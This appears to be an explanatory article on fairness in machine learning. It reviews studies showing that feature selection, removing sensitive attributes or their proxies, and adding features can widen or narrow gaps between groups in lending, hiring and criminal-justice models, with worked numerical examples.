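The researchers then searched for pairs of neighbouring datasets on which each selector had different effects. The table below shows the change in EOD on each pair, using logistic regression, next to the change from applying the same selector to the original data. It omits Bank Marketing because the study's text and results table contradict each other on that dataset.

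| Dataset | SelectKBest: neighbours | SelectKBest: original | SelectPercentile: neighbours | SelectPercentile: original | SelectFpr: neighbours | SelectFpr: original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | +0.23, −0.08 | 0 | +0.29, −0.44 | −0.02 | +0.10, −0.01 | 0 |
| COMPAS | +0.06, −0.04 | +0.05 | +0.08, −0.07 | +0.04 | +0.05, −0.03 | +0.04 |
| Law students | +0.05, −0.03 | +0.02 | +0.06, −0.02 | +0.02 | 0, 0 | +0.02 |
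| School students | +0.01, −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.02, −0.03 | 0 | +0.03, −0.02 | 0 |
| Heart patients | +0.10, −0.14 | +0.04 | +0.06, −0.33 | +0.04 | +0.10, −0.14 | 0 |

For each of the five datasets, SelectKBest widened the gap on one neighbour and narrowed it on the other. A programmer who ran it on one version of Adult could conclude that it does serious harm, while another who ran it on a very similar version could conclude that it helps a little. Its effects were much smaller with the other two classifiers, never changing EOD by more than 0.06, so the fragility is partly a property of logistic regression on these data.

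The largest improvements are less impressive than they look because F1 fell sharply. SelectPercentile lowered EOD by 0.44 on Adult and reduced accuracy by only 0.03, but it reduced F1 by 0.50. F1 combines the true positive rate with the share of favourable predictions that are correct, and it drops sharply when a model stops making favourable predictions. A model can do that on Adult and still be fairly accurate, and the selector had probably left it with too little information to do anything else. The 0.33 improvement on the heart data has the same problem, since F1 fell by 0.39.

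SelectFpr was the most consistent of the three, with no change for the law students. It probably dropped few features from the larger datasets, which would also explain why it had no effect on the original Adult data. But that doesn't explain why it made no difference to the original heart data, where it should have been strictest because that dataset is the smallest.

A practice that this study calls robust may still be unsafe for a bank to use, because it can be consistently harmful. In a separate comparison of the two Adult graphs, SelectKBest and SelectPercentile usually widened the gap but sometimes narrowed it, whereas SelectFpr widened it every time.

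### Dropping the sensitive attribute

Monjezi and colleagues tested dropping the sensitive attribute in the same way. They report that dropping sex lowered EOD by 0.13 on data from one causal graph and raised it by 0.09 on data from another, with almost no difference in F1, even though both datasets resemble Adult. The next section explains why removing a sensitive attribute has no fixed effect.

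The sizes of these changes are uncertain because they don't appear in the study's results table. For logistic regression on Adult, the table instead shows decreases of 0.01 and 0.47, with F1 losses of 0.22 and 0.65, far above the researchers' tolerance of 0.05. The table does support the claim that the direction can change. With decision trees, dropping sex raised EOD by 0.06 on one neighbour and lowered it by 0.06 on the other, while F1 barely changed. With support vector machines, EOD changed by +0.02 and −0.03.

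### Smaller effects on the original data

When Monjezi and colleagues repeated the tests on the original datasets, without causal graphs, the effects were much smaller. If we again leave out Bank Marketing, none of the three selectors changed EOD by more than 0.05. SelectKBest widened the gap on three of the five datasets, narrowed it on one and made no difference on Adult. Dropping the sensitive attribute narrowed the gap by between 0.02 and 0.09 on four datasets and widened it by 0.05 on the heart data. The heart data has so few patients that one or two of them could account for a change of that size.

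The researchers conclude that testing on the original data alone makes these practices look more reliable than they are. The warning is fair, but their comparison exaggerates the difference. For each dataset, they compare a single original result with the most contradictory pair they could find by searching thousands of candidate graphs. Such a search will find large effects even if they are rare. A bank would want to know how often a neighbouring dataset reverses the effect, and the two extremes don't show this.

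Some of the figures for the original data also look suspicious. In 13 of the 18 entries where EOD changed, accuracy changed by the same amount to two decimal places, ignoring the sign. Dropping sex from Adult reportedly lowered accuracy by nine percentage points without changing F1, which is hard to believe. SelectPercentile also reportedly left F1 unchanged on Adult, after discarding about nine features in ten. The accuracy or EOD column may contain a copying error, so the general finding of small effects is more trustworthy than any single number.

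### When the share of favourable outcomes shifts

The researchers also tested the practices under label shift, a change in the share of people with a favourable outcome. They cite US census data in which 30% of people earned over $50,000 in 2015 and 39% did in 2016. To imitate such a change, they added a random amount to each artificial person's probability of a favourable label and repeated the search.

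With logistic regression on Adult, dropping sex raised EOD by 0.24 on one neighbour and lowered it by 0.26 on the other. SelectPercentile changed EOD by +0.40 and −0.33, and SelectKBest by +0.06 and −0.27. On the heart data, SelectKBest raised EOD by up to 0.16 and SelectFpr by up to 0.12.

Monjezi and colleagues write that all four practices notably lacked robustness under label shift, but they also credit SelectFpr with considerable robustness both with and without a shift. Their results fall between these two claims. SelectFpr changed EOD by no more than 0.02 on Adult and both student datasets, but increased it by up to 0.08 on COMPAS and the heart data. A lender whose default rates are changing, for example at the start of a recession, has reason to repeat its fairness tests whichever selector it uses.

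### How realistic the neighbouring datasets are

These experiments don't establish that the direction of cause and effect determines whether feature selection is fair. Two graphs that fit the data equally well imply the same pattern of independence between the variables. With flexible enough formulas, both could generate exactly the same table, and a classifier trained on that table would be the same whichever way the arrows pointed. The differences between neighbours must therefore come from something else, such as the simple formulas or the random variation in the arrows' strengths. In every SelectFpr comparison, the two graphs had identical arrows and differed only in the strengths of those arrows.

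The formulas are mostly linear. For example, weekly hours might rise by a fixed amount with each step in education, whatever the person's sex or occupation. Real relationships are seldom that regular, and the researchers acknowledge that linear models may not capture them. The researchers also assume there are no hidden confounders, meaning unrecorded variables that influence two or more of the recorded ones. Adult has no column for young children at home, which could affect both a person's hours and their choice of occupation. Without this information, an algorithm may wrongly draw an arrow between hours and occupation.

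Some of the graphs are also implausible. An algorithm may find that an arrow from occupation to gender fits the data as well as the reverse, but a person's job almost never determines their sex. Monjezi and colleagues interpret such an arrow as occupation affecting how society perceives gender, but this doesn't fit Adult well, because the column records the respondent's sex, not other people's perceptions. A bank could use its own knowledge to rule out such graphs before the search, and might then find fewer contradictions.

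The study measures fairness only by EOD, so it would miss a selector that changed only false positive rates. Monjezi and colleagues note that their framework could use other metrics, but their EOD results can't be compared directly with Biswas and Rajan's SPD figure for German Credit. A bank that cares about approval rates would have to measure them itself.

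## Why does removing a sensitive attribute or its proxies not reliably make a model fair?

Monjezi and colleagues found that dropping sex from a model could narrow or widen the gap between groups, even on closely similar datasets. This contradicts the assumption behind fairness through unawareness, that the gap can only narrow. The assumption rests on the fact that a model without sex as an input gives the same score to a man and a woman whose other features match. But that score is roughly the average outcome of everyone in the training data with those features, so it depends on the proportion of men and women among them. This averaging can carry past discrimination into the model through the other features. It can also erase a real difference between men and women that is needed to judge people correctly.

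### How past discrimination survives the removal of sex

Suppose an employer's managers used to hire 60% of male applicants and 40% of equally qualified female applicants. The employer trains a model on their decisions and leaves sex out. One of the remaining features records whether an applicant has a gap in their career, which 80% of the women and 20% of the men do. The managers ignored these gaps, and the gaps have no bearing on the job. With 100 women and 100 men, the training data look like this:

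| | Women | Men | Hired in total | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career gap | 80, of whom 32 hired | 20, of whom 12 hired | 44 of 100 | 0.44 |
| No career gap | 20, of whom 8 hired | 80, of whom 48 hired | 56 of 100 | 0.56 |

The average score is 0.8 × 0.44 + 0.2 × 0.56 = 0.464 for women and 0.536 for men. The difference of 0.072 is 36% of the original difference of 0.20, so removing sex eliminated almost two thirds of the managers' bias. The career-gap feature reproduced the rest. Because most people with a career gap are women, the model now penalises career gaps, which the managers never did. This also lowers the scores of men with career gaps.

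The effect on decisions can be larger than the effect on scores. If the employer interviews everyone who scores above one half, it will interview 80% of the men and 20% of the women, which is three times the managers' gap. Leaving sex out still helped, because a model that used it would have scored every man above the cut-off and every woman below it.

Deleting the career-gap feature would solve the problem here, but real data usually contain several proxies. Suppose a second feature, past part-time work, also applies to 80% of women and 20% of men, and is unrelated to career gaps among people of the same sex. With both features, the model reconstructs 53% of the original gap. Deleting either one only lowers this to 36%.

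*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) gives a condition under which unawareness works. It defines a proxy causally, as something observable that correlates with the sensitive attribute and shouldn't affect the decision, such as an applicant's first name. If the proxy doesn't influence any of the model's features, directly or indirectly, unawareness is enough to prevent discrimination through that proxy. A first name doesn't cause career gaps, so an employer can prevent discrimination through names by deleting them, unless earlier employers rejected people because of their names and so affected the work histories that the model receives. The condition also doesn't address career gaps that result from sex in other ways.

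### How a blind model misjudges people

Suppose that men with a given criminal record reoffend at a rate of 50% and women with the same record at 30%, and that this difference is real. If there are equal numbers of men and women, a sex-blind model scores them all at 40%. It overstates the women's risk by ten percentage points and understates the men's by ten.

The error is larger for the smaller group. Most defendants are men. If men make up four fifths of the people with this record, the model gives everyone with the record a score of 46%, which is 4 points too low for the men and 16 points too high for the women. A court that detained everyone who scored above 45% would detain all of these women, although only 30% of them would reoffend.

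The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this argument in 2016, when a defendant objected to the use of gender in his COMPAS risk score. The court reasoned that a tool that ignored sex would "misclassify both genders" (Yang and Dobbie, 2020, *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*).

If men and women have similar records, a sex-blind model gives them similar average scores, so comparing the averages wouldn't reveal the unfairness. Elzayn and Goldin call this unfairness miscalibration within groups.

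Removing a sensitive attribute can also hurt a group that is already disadvantaged, because the model can no longer adjust for differences between groups. In *Ignorance isn't bliss*, Reid and O'Callaghan simulated hiring with a model that used two features, gender and years of experience. Women made up about 34% of applicants and had less experience on average, even among suitable applicants. The model adjusted for this by scoring men lower than women with the same experience, and 27% of the people it selected were women. When Reid and O'Callaghan removed gender, women's share fell to 17% and accuracy fell from 77% to 74%, because the model passed over suitable women in favour of less suitable men with more experience. They designed the data to have this structure, so the simulation shows that removing a sensitive attribute can cause this harm, but not how often it does.

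### A formula that covers both effects

For a linear model, one formula describes both reconstruction and lost distinctions. Let *Y* be the outcome, *X* a feature, and *G* the sensitive attribute, coded 1 for one group and 0 for the other:

$$Y = b_0 + bX + cG + \text{error}$$

Here *b* is the weight on the feature when comparing people in the same group, and *c* is the difference between the groups when comparing people with the same feature. If the developer leaves *G* out and retrains the model, the weight on *X* changes:

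$$\text{weight on } X \text{ without } G = b + ca$$

*a* measures how well *X* predicts *G*. For a yes-or-no feature, it is the proportion of people with the feature who are in group 1, minus the proportion of people without the feature who are in group 1. Economists call the extra term *ca* omitted-variable bias. In the hiring example, with *G* = 1 for women, *b* is 0, *c* is −0.20 and *a* is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The career gap therefore gets a weight of −0.20 × 0.6 = −0.12, which is the difference between the scores of 0.44 and 0.56.

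Yang and Dobbie give an invented example in which a model predicts which of 100 defendants, 50 Black and 50 white, will miss a court date. Eight in ten of the Black defendants and three in ten of the white defendants have a prior criminal record. When race is an input, a record adds 0.541 to the predicted risk and being Black adds 0.330. Without race, a record adds 0.707. The additional 0.166 is there only because people with a record are more likely to be Black, and it also raises the predicted risk for white defendants with a record.

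The formula also gives the gap between the groups' average scores. Let *D* be the difference between the groups' average *X*, and let *R*² be the share of the variation in *G* that the other features explain. *R*² ranges from 0, if those features carry no information about the group, to 1, if they identify it perfectly.

| Version of the model | Gap in average scores | Gap in Yang and Dobbie's example |
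|---|---|---|
| With *G* | *bD* + *c* | 0.60 |
| Without *G* | *bD* + *R*²*c* | 0.35 |
| With *G* in training, but the same value of *G* for everyone at prediction | *bD* | 0.27 |

Leaving out the sensitive attribute removes *c*, but the other features put back *R*²*c*. When *R*² is high, this reconstruction dominates and the model hardly changes. Lost distinctions matter most when *R*² is low and *c* reflects a real difference between the groups, because the model then loses that information. If *c* is close to zero, removal makes little difference whatever the value of *R*².

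The sign of *c* determines whether removal narrows or widens the gap. When *c* adds to a group's disadvantage, as in the hiring example, removal narrows the gap. In Reid and O'Callaghan's simulation, *c* partly made up for women's shorter careers, so removal widened the gap.

The data can't show whether *c* is legitimate. In both the hiring and reoffending examples, *c* is −0.20 for women, and a blind model dilutes it in the same way. We approve of the dilution in hiring and object to it in reoffending only because the examples stipulate that the managers discriminated and that the women really did reoffend less. A bank or a court would have to learn from outside the dataset whether *c* reflects discrimination or a real difference.

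The formula is exact for average scores from a linear regression, but only a guide for decision trees or for approval rates after a cut-off.

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) traces this way of thinking about proxies back at least to a report by the US Federal Trade Commission. The paper suggests a simple audit that compares a model trained with the sensitive attribute to one trained without it, to see how much more heavily the second relies on the suspected proxy. It also points out that when two features overlap, an auditor can find that either one is a proxy for the other, depending on which they test. Someone therefore has to specify beforehand which feature is the suspected proxy and which is the protected characteristic.

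### Leaving out the attribute in four public programmes

Most tests of unawareness use standard benchmark datasets. In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) instead used problems from their work with government agencies, plus one with public data so that others could repeat the experiment. Each model picks a limited number of cases for help or inspection, such as the 500 people at highest risk of going back to jail.

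Being picked is the favourable outcome here, so the true positive rate is the share of people who needed help that the model picked. Lamba and colleagues compared groups by the ratio of these rates, where 1 means parity. They trained the models on earlier years and tested them on later ones, as an agency would have to.

| Setting | What the model predicts | Number of features | Sensitive attribute | Effect of leaving it out |
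|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | Return to jail within a year | 3,465 | Race | Somewhat less fair on average |
| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | A violation within a year | 1,657 | Median income | None |
| School dropout in El Salvador | Not returning the next year | 220 | Age relative to grade | Somewhat fairer, but less precise |
| Crowdfunding for US classrooms | A project missing its funding goal | 319 | Poverty level | Somewhat fairer |

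The original models had disparities of 30% to 100%. Removal helped in two settings but didn't eliminate the disparity in either. The housing result matches the formula's prediction for a high *R*². That model also used house prices and census data, which probably revealed an area's income almost completely. In El Salvador, being old for one's grade probably does help predict dropping out, which would explain why the model became less precise without it.

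These four settings show that an agency can't count on removal to help, though they are too few to estimate how often it does. The methods that eliminated the disparities in all four settings used a separate cut-off for each group, with no appreciable loss of accuracy. An agency can use separate cut-offs only if it knows each person's group when it makes the decision, and under unawareness it doesn't have that information.

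### Removing the proxies as well

If other features reveal a sensitive attribute, they can be removed along with the attribute itself. Yuan, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tried both steps on public health data in *Assessing Fairness in Classification Parity of Machine Learning Models in Healthcare*. They define fairness as low variance in model performance between groups. Their performance measures include recall (the true positive rate) and AUC (the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one).

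Dropping only the sensitive attribute usually reduced the variance by 10% to 30%, and sometimes by more than 60%, while performance hardly changed. The absolute improvements were smaller than these percentages suggest. For a random forest that predicted the length of a hospital stay, dropping gender cut the variance in AUC by 59%, but this only shrank the gap between men and women from 0.018 to 0.012. It didn't always help. For logistic regression on the same task, the gap in recall widened from 0.022 to 0.036.

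Yuan and colleagues found that removing proxies made a thyroid disease detection model perform worse overall and less evenly across groups. From the model's five most important features, they removed those strongly correlated with age or gender, and the variance between groups rose on every measure they report. Without the gender proxies, recall dropped from 0.967 to 0.959 for women and barely changed for men. Without the age proxies, precision fell from 0.954 to 0.930 for patients aged 40 and under but rose slightly for those aged 41 to 70.

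Deleting the features again seems to have removed distinctions the model needed. The features were correlated with gender or age, but they were also important for detecting the disease, more so in some groups than in others. The evidence is thin, though, because the thyroid data cover 3,772 patients and these differences may reflect only a few of them. Yuan and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and caution that some differences may not be statistically significant.

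Removing proxies did better in a larger and more careful experiment. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) used five tabular datasets and two collections of medical images. All of its models leave out the sensitive attribute, so every result tests fairness through unawareness. The researchers damaged the training data in controlled ways, left the test data unchanged, and repeated each experiment ten times.

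To imitate label bias, they changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable. They measured proxy strength by the AUC of a model that predicts the sensitive attribute from the other features, which is 0.5 if those features reveal nothing about the group and 1 if they identify it perfectly. The gaps in this table are EOD with the sign reversed, so a positive number means the disadvantaged group does worse.

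| Dataset and sensitive attribute | Proxy strength | Gap with original labels | Gap with 20% of labels changed | Gap with all of them changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, gender | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| US communities and crime, race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Adult, gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
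| German Credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Employment in US census data, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

When proxies were strong, the models reproduced the label bias almost as if they had received the sensitive attribute. The bias had little effect on the gap between groups when proxies were weak, even if every favourable label in the disadvantaged group had been changed. In the census data, changing the labels lowered the true positive rate of both groups. A model that can't tell the groups apart has to spread the penalty over everyone with similar features, as the hiring model did with career gaps.

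Strong proxies don't create a gap by themselves. The X-ray images identify a patient's gender almost perfectly, yet with the original labels the gap was only 0.01. This matches the formula, where *R*²*c* is small whenever *c* is small, even if *R*² is high.

The eight cases differ in many ways besides proxy strength, so Ceccon and colleagues also removed features from the same dataset one by one, starting with the one most correlated with the sensitive attribute. This reduced the damage from label bias, especially on Adult. With the original labels, removing just the strongest proxy greatly reduced the gap by marital status on Adult, but made a barely noticeable difference on the census data. Adult has a column for family relationship, with values such as "husband" and "wife", that nearly duplicates marital status. Few datasets contain such an obvious proxy, so the Adult result is probably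 a best case.

They also tested the common belief that models are unfair because the training data contain too few people from the disadvantaged group. Removing the group entirely from the training data raised the gap by gender from 0.08 to 0.21 on Adult and from 0.01 to 0.06 on the X-rays. The gap by marital status on Adult fell from 0.36 to 0.29, and the change in the other five cases was not statistically significant. For these datasets, biased labels were a much bigger problem than underrepresentation.

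### Training with the attribute and neutralising it afterwards

A developer can stop reconstruction without deleting any proxies. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a method with two steps:

1. Train the model with the sensitive attribute among its inputs. The proxies then no longer have to stand in for it, so each gets the weight *b* instead of *b* + *ca*.
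2. When the model scores people, give it the same value of the sensitive attribute for everyone, namely the population average.

In the hiring example, when the model is trained with sex as a feature, the weight on sex accounts for the whole 0.20 difference, and the career gap gets a weight of zero. The employer then enters every applicant as 50% female, so everyone scores 0.50. Leaving sex out of training would have kept a difference of 0.072 between men's and women's average scores. As with unawareness, two applicants who differ only in sex get the same score.

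Pope and Sydnor illustrate the method with data from a US system that profiles people who claim unemployment benefits. They find that the method eliminates proxy effects and keeps more predictive accuracy than banning the contentious features. This makes sense because a postcode or a credit score usually carries some information besides race, which the method keeps.

Holding the sensitive attribute constant doesn't restore the distinctions lost by removing it. In the reoffending example, men and women with the same record would again all score 40%. In Reid and O'Callaghan's simulation, a model with gender held constant would rank applicants by experience alone, just as the blind model did. The method suits cases where *c* comes from discrimination, but does harm where *c* corrects a misleading feature.

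It also leaves the gap *bD*, which comes from differences in the features. In Yang and Dobbie's example, neutralising race still leaves Black defendants with an average predicted risk of 0.64, compared with 0.37 for white defendants, because more Black defendants have a record. If the police arrested Black people more readily than white people, the records reflect that discrimination and the method preserves it.

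Replacing a sensitive attribute with its average value works best for simple linear models. A decision tree can't sensibly use a value such as "50% female". A developer can instead score each applicant twice, once as a man and once as a woman, and average the two scores.

Yang and Dobbie's own data suggest that reconstruction is sometimes a small problem. They fitted linear models to 264,379 New York City cases of Black and white men released before trial to predict who would miss a court date. With race as an input, being Black added 3.5 percentage points to the predicted risk. Leaving race out changed the other weights only slightly. For instance, the reduction in predicted risk for a drink-driving charge grew from 6.4 to 7.2 points.

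Yang and Dobbie's tables imply that dropping race would cut the gap in average scores from about 6 points to about 3, and that neutralising race instead would cut it by at most about half a point more. They treat any proxy effect as unwarranted and conclude that commonly used risk tools are not race-neutral. They are right by that standard, but the proxy effect in this dataset is far smaller than in their invented example.

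They also propose training the model on white defendants only and then applying it to everyone, for cases where the data on one group are less trustworthy. In the invented example, this leaves average risks of 0.20 for white and 0.53 for Black defendants. Ceccon and colleagues ran a similar test by changing 20% of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels and then excluding the group from training. The gap narrowed in six of the eight cases, but the change was clearly larger than the variation between runs only for marital status on the Adult dataset.

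In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) remove group differences from the inputs only among people with the same true outcome, such as defendants who would all have come to court if released. A court never observes this outcome for the people it detains, so they use the nearly random assignment of bail judges in New York to address the missing data. They report that their algorithms eliminated discrimination among people with the same true outcome and also made more accurate predictions.

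### When leaving the attribute out is reasonable

The case for leaving out the sensitive attribute is strongest when the labels are biased and the proxies are weak. The hiring model that didn't use applicants' sex was less biased than the managers whose decisions it learned from, at least in its average scores. Label bias that severely harmed Ceccon and colleagues' blind models on Adult did little harm to them on COMPAS and the census data. A model that used race or sex could have learned the bias directly. Pope and Sydnor's method may do better, but it needs the attribute for everyone in the training data, and many organisations don't have it or may not legally use it.

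Removing the sensitive attribute may also reduce accuracy very little. In the New York data, a model using all the inputs explained 4.5% of the variation in missed court dates, and removing race lowered this to 4.3%.

Including a sensitive attribute also creates a risk of misuse. A model that takes race as an input can treat people differently because of their race, and applicants cannot tell whether it works for or against them. An outside auditor can easily confirm that the column is missing, but would find it much harder to confirm that a company neutralises it every time it scores someone, as Pope and Sydnor's second step requires. Without the column, a company that wants to discriminate can still pick features it knows to be proxies, but doing so takes more effort and leaves evidence in the feature set.

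A bank can accept all of these arguments and still keep its records of sex or race for testing, in a separate table that the scoring system can't read.

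## Why can one added feature help one group or metric and hurt another?

A feature can widen the gap between groups without being a proxy for anything, if it is more accurate for one group than for the other. A later feature may then close the gap, so fairness doesn't necessarily rise or fall steadily as features are added.

### A test that works better for one group

Suppose two groups of 100 people apply to a bank for loans, and 50 in each group would repay. The bank approves anyone whose estimated probability of repayment is at least one half. With no features, every estimate is one half, so the bank approves everyone, and SPD and EOD are both zero.

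The bank then buys a pass-or-fail credit test. The test correctly classifies 90% of repayers and 90% of non-repayers in the privileged group, but only 60% of each in the unprivileged group. In the privileged group, 45 of the 50 repayers pass, along with 5 non-repayers. In the unprivileged group, 30 repayers and 20 non-repayers pass. If the bank approves everyone who passes, EOD is 0.60 − 0.90 = −0.30. SPD is still zero, because 50 people pass in each group. AOD is also zero, because it averages the −0.30 gap among repayers with a +0.30 gap among non-repayers.

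Predictions became more accurate for both groups, but the bank now refuses 20 creditworthy people in one group and only five in the other.

Next the bank obtains rent records, which exist only for the unprivileged group and are right 90% of the time. If the errors in the two sources are unrelated, the model should follow the rent record whenever it disagrees with the test. It then approves 45 of the 50 repayers in each group, and EOD returns to zero. A researcher comparing the first two models would conclude that adding features harms fairness, while one comparing the last two would conclude the opposite, which is another way studies of larger feature sets can conflict.

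An audit for proxies would give the wrong answer on both features in this example. It would clear the test result, which carries no information about an applicant's group because half of each group passes. It would flag the rent record, because whether an applicant has one identifies their group perfectly, even though adding that feature closed the gap.

### Why better predictions can widen the approval gap

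Now suppose that 60 people in the privileged group and 40 in the unprivileged group would repay, and that everything else is the same.

| Inputs | Accuracy | EOD | SPD if 50 in each group would repay | SPD if 60 and 40 would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test | 0.75 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Test and rent record | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | −0.16 |
| Enough to predict perfectly | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |

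When the groups have different base rates, adding the rent record removes the gap in true positive rates but widens the gap in approval rates. In the unprivileged group, correct approvals rise from 24 to 36 while mistaken approvals fall from 24 to 6, so total approvals fall from 48 to 42.

The top and bottom rows match the earlier loan examples and hold for any dataset. If added features take a model from giving everyone the same answer to predicting perfectly, SPD ends at the difference in base rates, while EOD ends at zero, where it started. In between, each new feature can raise or lower either metric.

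### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

EOD compares predictions with recorded outcomes, so label bias can make a bad feature look fair. Suppose 50 people in each group repaid, but the bank's staff wrongly recorded 20 of the unprivileged group's repayers as defaulters. The bank can add one of two features. The first, a risk flag set by the same staff, matches the records exactly. The second matches who actually repaid.

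| Feature | Accuracy on the records | EOD on the records | AOD on the records | SPD | True EOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff risk flag | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Real repayment behaviour | 0.90 | 0 | +0.14 | 0 | 0 |

EOD is the same for both features, and accuracy and AOD are both better with the wrong one. SPD differs between the two because it doesn't use the labels. But SPD would also be −0.20 if those 20 people really had defaulted, so the bank would need evidence from outside the table, such as a sample of re-checked loan files, to find out whether they had. Ceccon and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping a clean test set, which a bank doesn't have.

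An extra feature can make predictions of the true outcome worse. According to *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023), developers should exclude a feature if, among people who match on all the other features, its correlations with the recorded outcome and the true outcome have opposite signs.

Geography can have this effect in a model trained to predict arrest. Suppose two people each have three earlier arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area and the other in a lightly policed area. The first person probably committed fewer offences to collect the same record, so adding geography should lower their estimated risk of offending. But police are also more likely to arrest that person again, so a model trained on arrests raises the estimate instead. Developers can't easily check for this conflict directly, because they don't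 have data on the true outcome. In practice, they have to reason from how the records were produced, as this example does.

### Finding out whether features are the problem

If the labels are sound, a developer who finds an error gap still has to work out whether to collect more people, change the model or collect more features. The split of errors into noise (*N*), bias (*B*) and variance (*V*) by Chen and colleagues helps with this choice, though their analysis explicitly sets label bias aside. The gap in average error between groups 0 and 1 is

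$$\big|(N_0 - N_1) + (B_0 - B_1) + (V_0 - V_1)\big|$$

The same split applies to the overall error rate, the false positive rate and the false negative rate. When the bank had only the credit test, noise was 0.10 in one group and 0.40 in the other, which accounted for the whole gap in error rates. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can equalise their errors unless it gets new information or departs from the best available predictions. The bank could do the latter by deliberately making worse decisions about the privileged group.

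They applied this to three tasks. On the Adult dataset, a random forest without sex as an input missed 38.8% of the men with high incomes and 44.8% of the women. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 rows cut the gap in false negative rates by 40%. Their fitted curves imply that with unlimited data that gap would shrink to about 0.04, while the gap in false positive rates would stay near 0.08.

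In the Adult dataset, which group lacks information depends on the metric. Estimates of the noise were higher for men (0.10 to 0.19) than for women (0.04 to 0.07), probably because guessing that a woman in this data is not a high earner is usually right. But the model was worse at identifying high earners among women than among men. A new feature that reduced the noise for men might not help the model identify high-earning women.

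Chen and colleagues decide what data to collect by looking for subgroups where the gap is unusually large. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In other occupations, the figures were 54.3% and 46.1%. They suggest that the existing features predict managers' pay better for men than for women, and that finer job categories might help. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by collecting those categories and retraining the model.

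The second task was to predict deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. The error rate for cancer patients ranged from 0.12 to 0.30 across five ethnic groups, which makes cancer patients good candidates for extra measurements. Some of that range may be due to chance, because only 2.2% of all the patients were Asian and 3.4% Hispanic. In the third task, predicting the ratings in book reviews, the mean squared error was 0.358 for female authors and 0.224 for male authors. Chen and colleagues estimate that more reviews of women's books might eliminate this gap without new features.

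*Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea by estimating the best accuracy any model could achieve on a dataset while meeting a fairness constraint. Unfairness that remains at this limit is "aleatoric", meaning it comes from the data, and a model's shortfall from the limit is "epistemic". On standard datasets such as Adult and COMPAS, the best existing fairness methods were already close to the limit. When values were missing in different patterns for different groups, the limit itself got worse and the methods became much less effective. If one group's records have many more gaps, filling them is likely to help more than improving the algorithm.

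Missing features also make it unfair to judge a model by comparing raw errors. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) study hospital patients who have had different sets of tests. They prove that if two sets of patients come from the same population and one has had extra tests, that set's lowest achievable error is no higher than the other's, provided the model can ignore the extra tests. Training methods that focus on whichever patients have the highest error may therefore focus on people whose predictions can't be improved. Konti and colleagues instead focus on excess loss, the difference between a group's error and an estimate of its lowest achievable error.

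This makes sense for training but would be a poor definition of fairness. The bank's model with only the credit test has zero excess loss for both groups, but it still rejects 20 creditworthy people in one of them.

### Equal noise, unequal errors

Even a feature that is equally accurate for everyone can produce a gap between groups. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2019) proves this for linear regression, even when the labels are correct, the training data are unlimited, and the same formula links the true features to the outcome in both groups. The model receives each feature with random error that averages zero and has the same spread for everyone. Leaving a feature out is the extreme case, equivalent to infinite noise.

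Suppose a college wants to estimate applicants' true skill from an exam. Two groups of equal size have average skills of 40 and 60 points, with a standard deviation of 10 within each group, and the exam adds random error with a standard deviation of 10. Because an extreme exam score is partly luck, the best prediction moves every score towards the overall average of 50. It keeps two thirds of each score's distance from 50, because the variance of true skill is 200 and the variance of the scores is 300. The model therefore underrates the group with an average skill of 60, predicting 56.7 on average, and overrates the group with an average skill of 40, predicting 43.3. The difference between their average errors is 6.7 points.

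If the college adds group membership as a feature, the average error becomes zero in both groups. But the model now moves each score towards the applicant's own group average, and does so more strongly than before, with a slope of one half. As a result, two equally skilled applicants from different groups get predictions that differ by 10 points on average. A more reliable exam would reduce both this gap and the gap in average errors that the added feature removes.

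With no features, the model would predict 50 for everyone. SPD and EOD would both be zero, their fairest value, but the difference in average over- or underrating would be 20 points, the largest it can be in this example. A researcher who added exams one at a time could therefore report that fairness improved as measured by over- or underrating and worsened as measured by SPD and EOD.

Khani and Liang tested the theory by adding noise to real features or removing them in random order. In data on crime rates in 1,994 US communities, the gaps between groups grew. In data on law students' grades, the gaps between racial groups grew when race wasn't an input, but the gap between men and women didn't grow, because they had similar averages. The theory predicts both results, although the real data didn't meet its assumptions.

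Using group membership also made unfairness persist longer. When the researchers reweighted the data so that the groups became alike, the model that didn't use group membership immediately stopped underrating one group, while the model that used it kept underrating that group and improved only gradually as retraining diluted the old data. Khani and Liang point out that adding more rows won't remove the effect of feature noise. They suggest measuring the same feature repeatedly, such as by having applicants sit an exam twice, to estimate the noise and correct for it.

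### Removing a feature that adds no information

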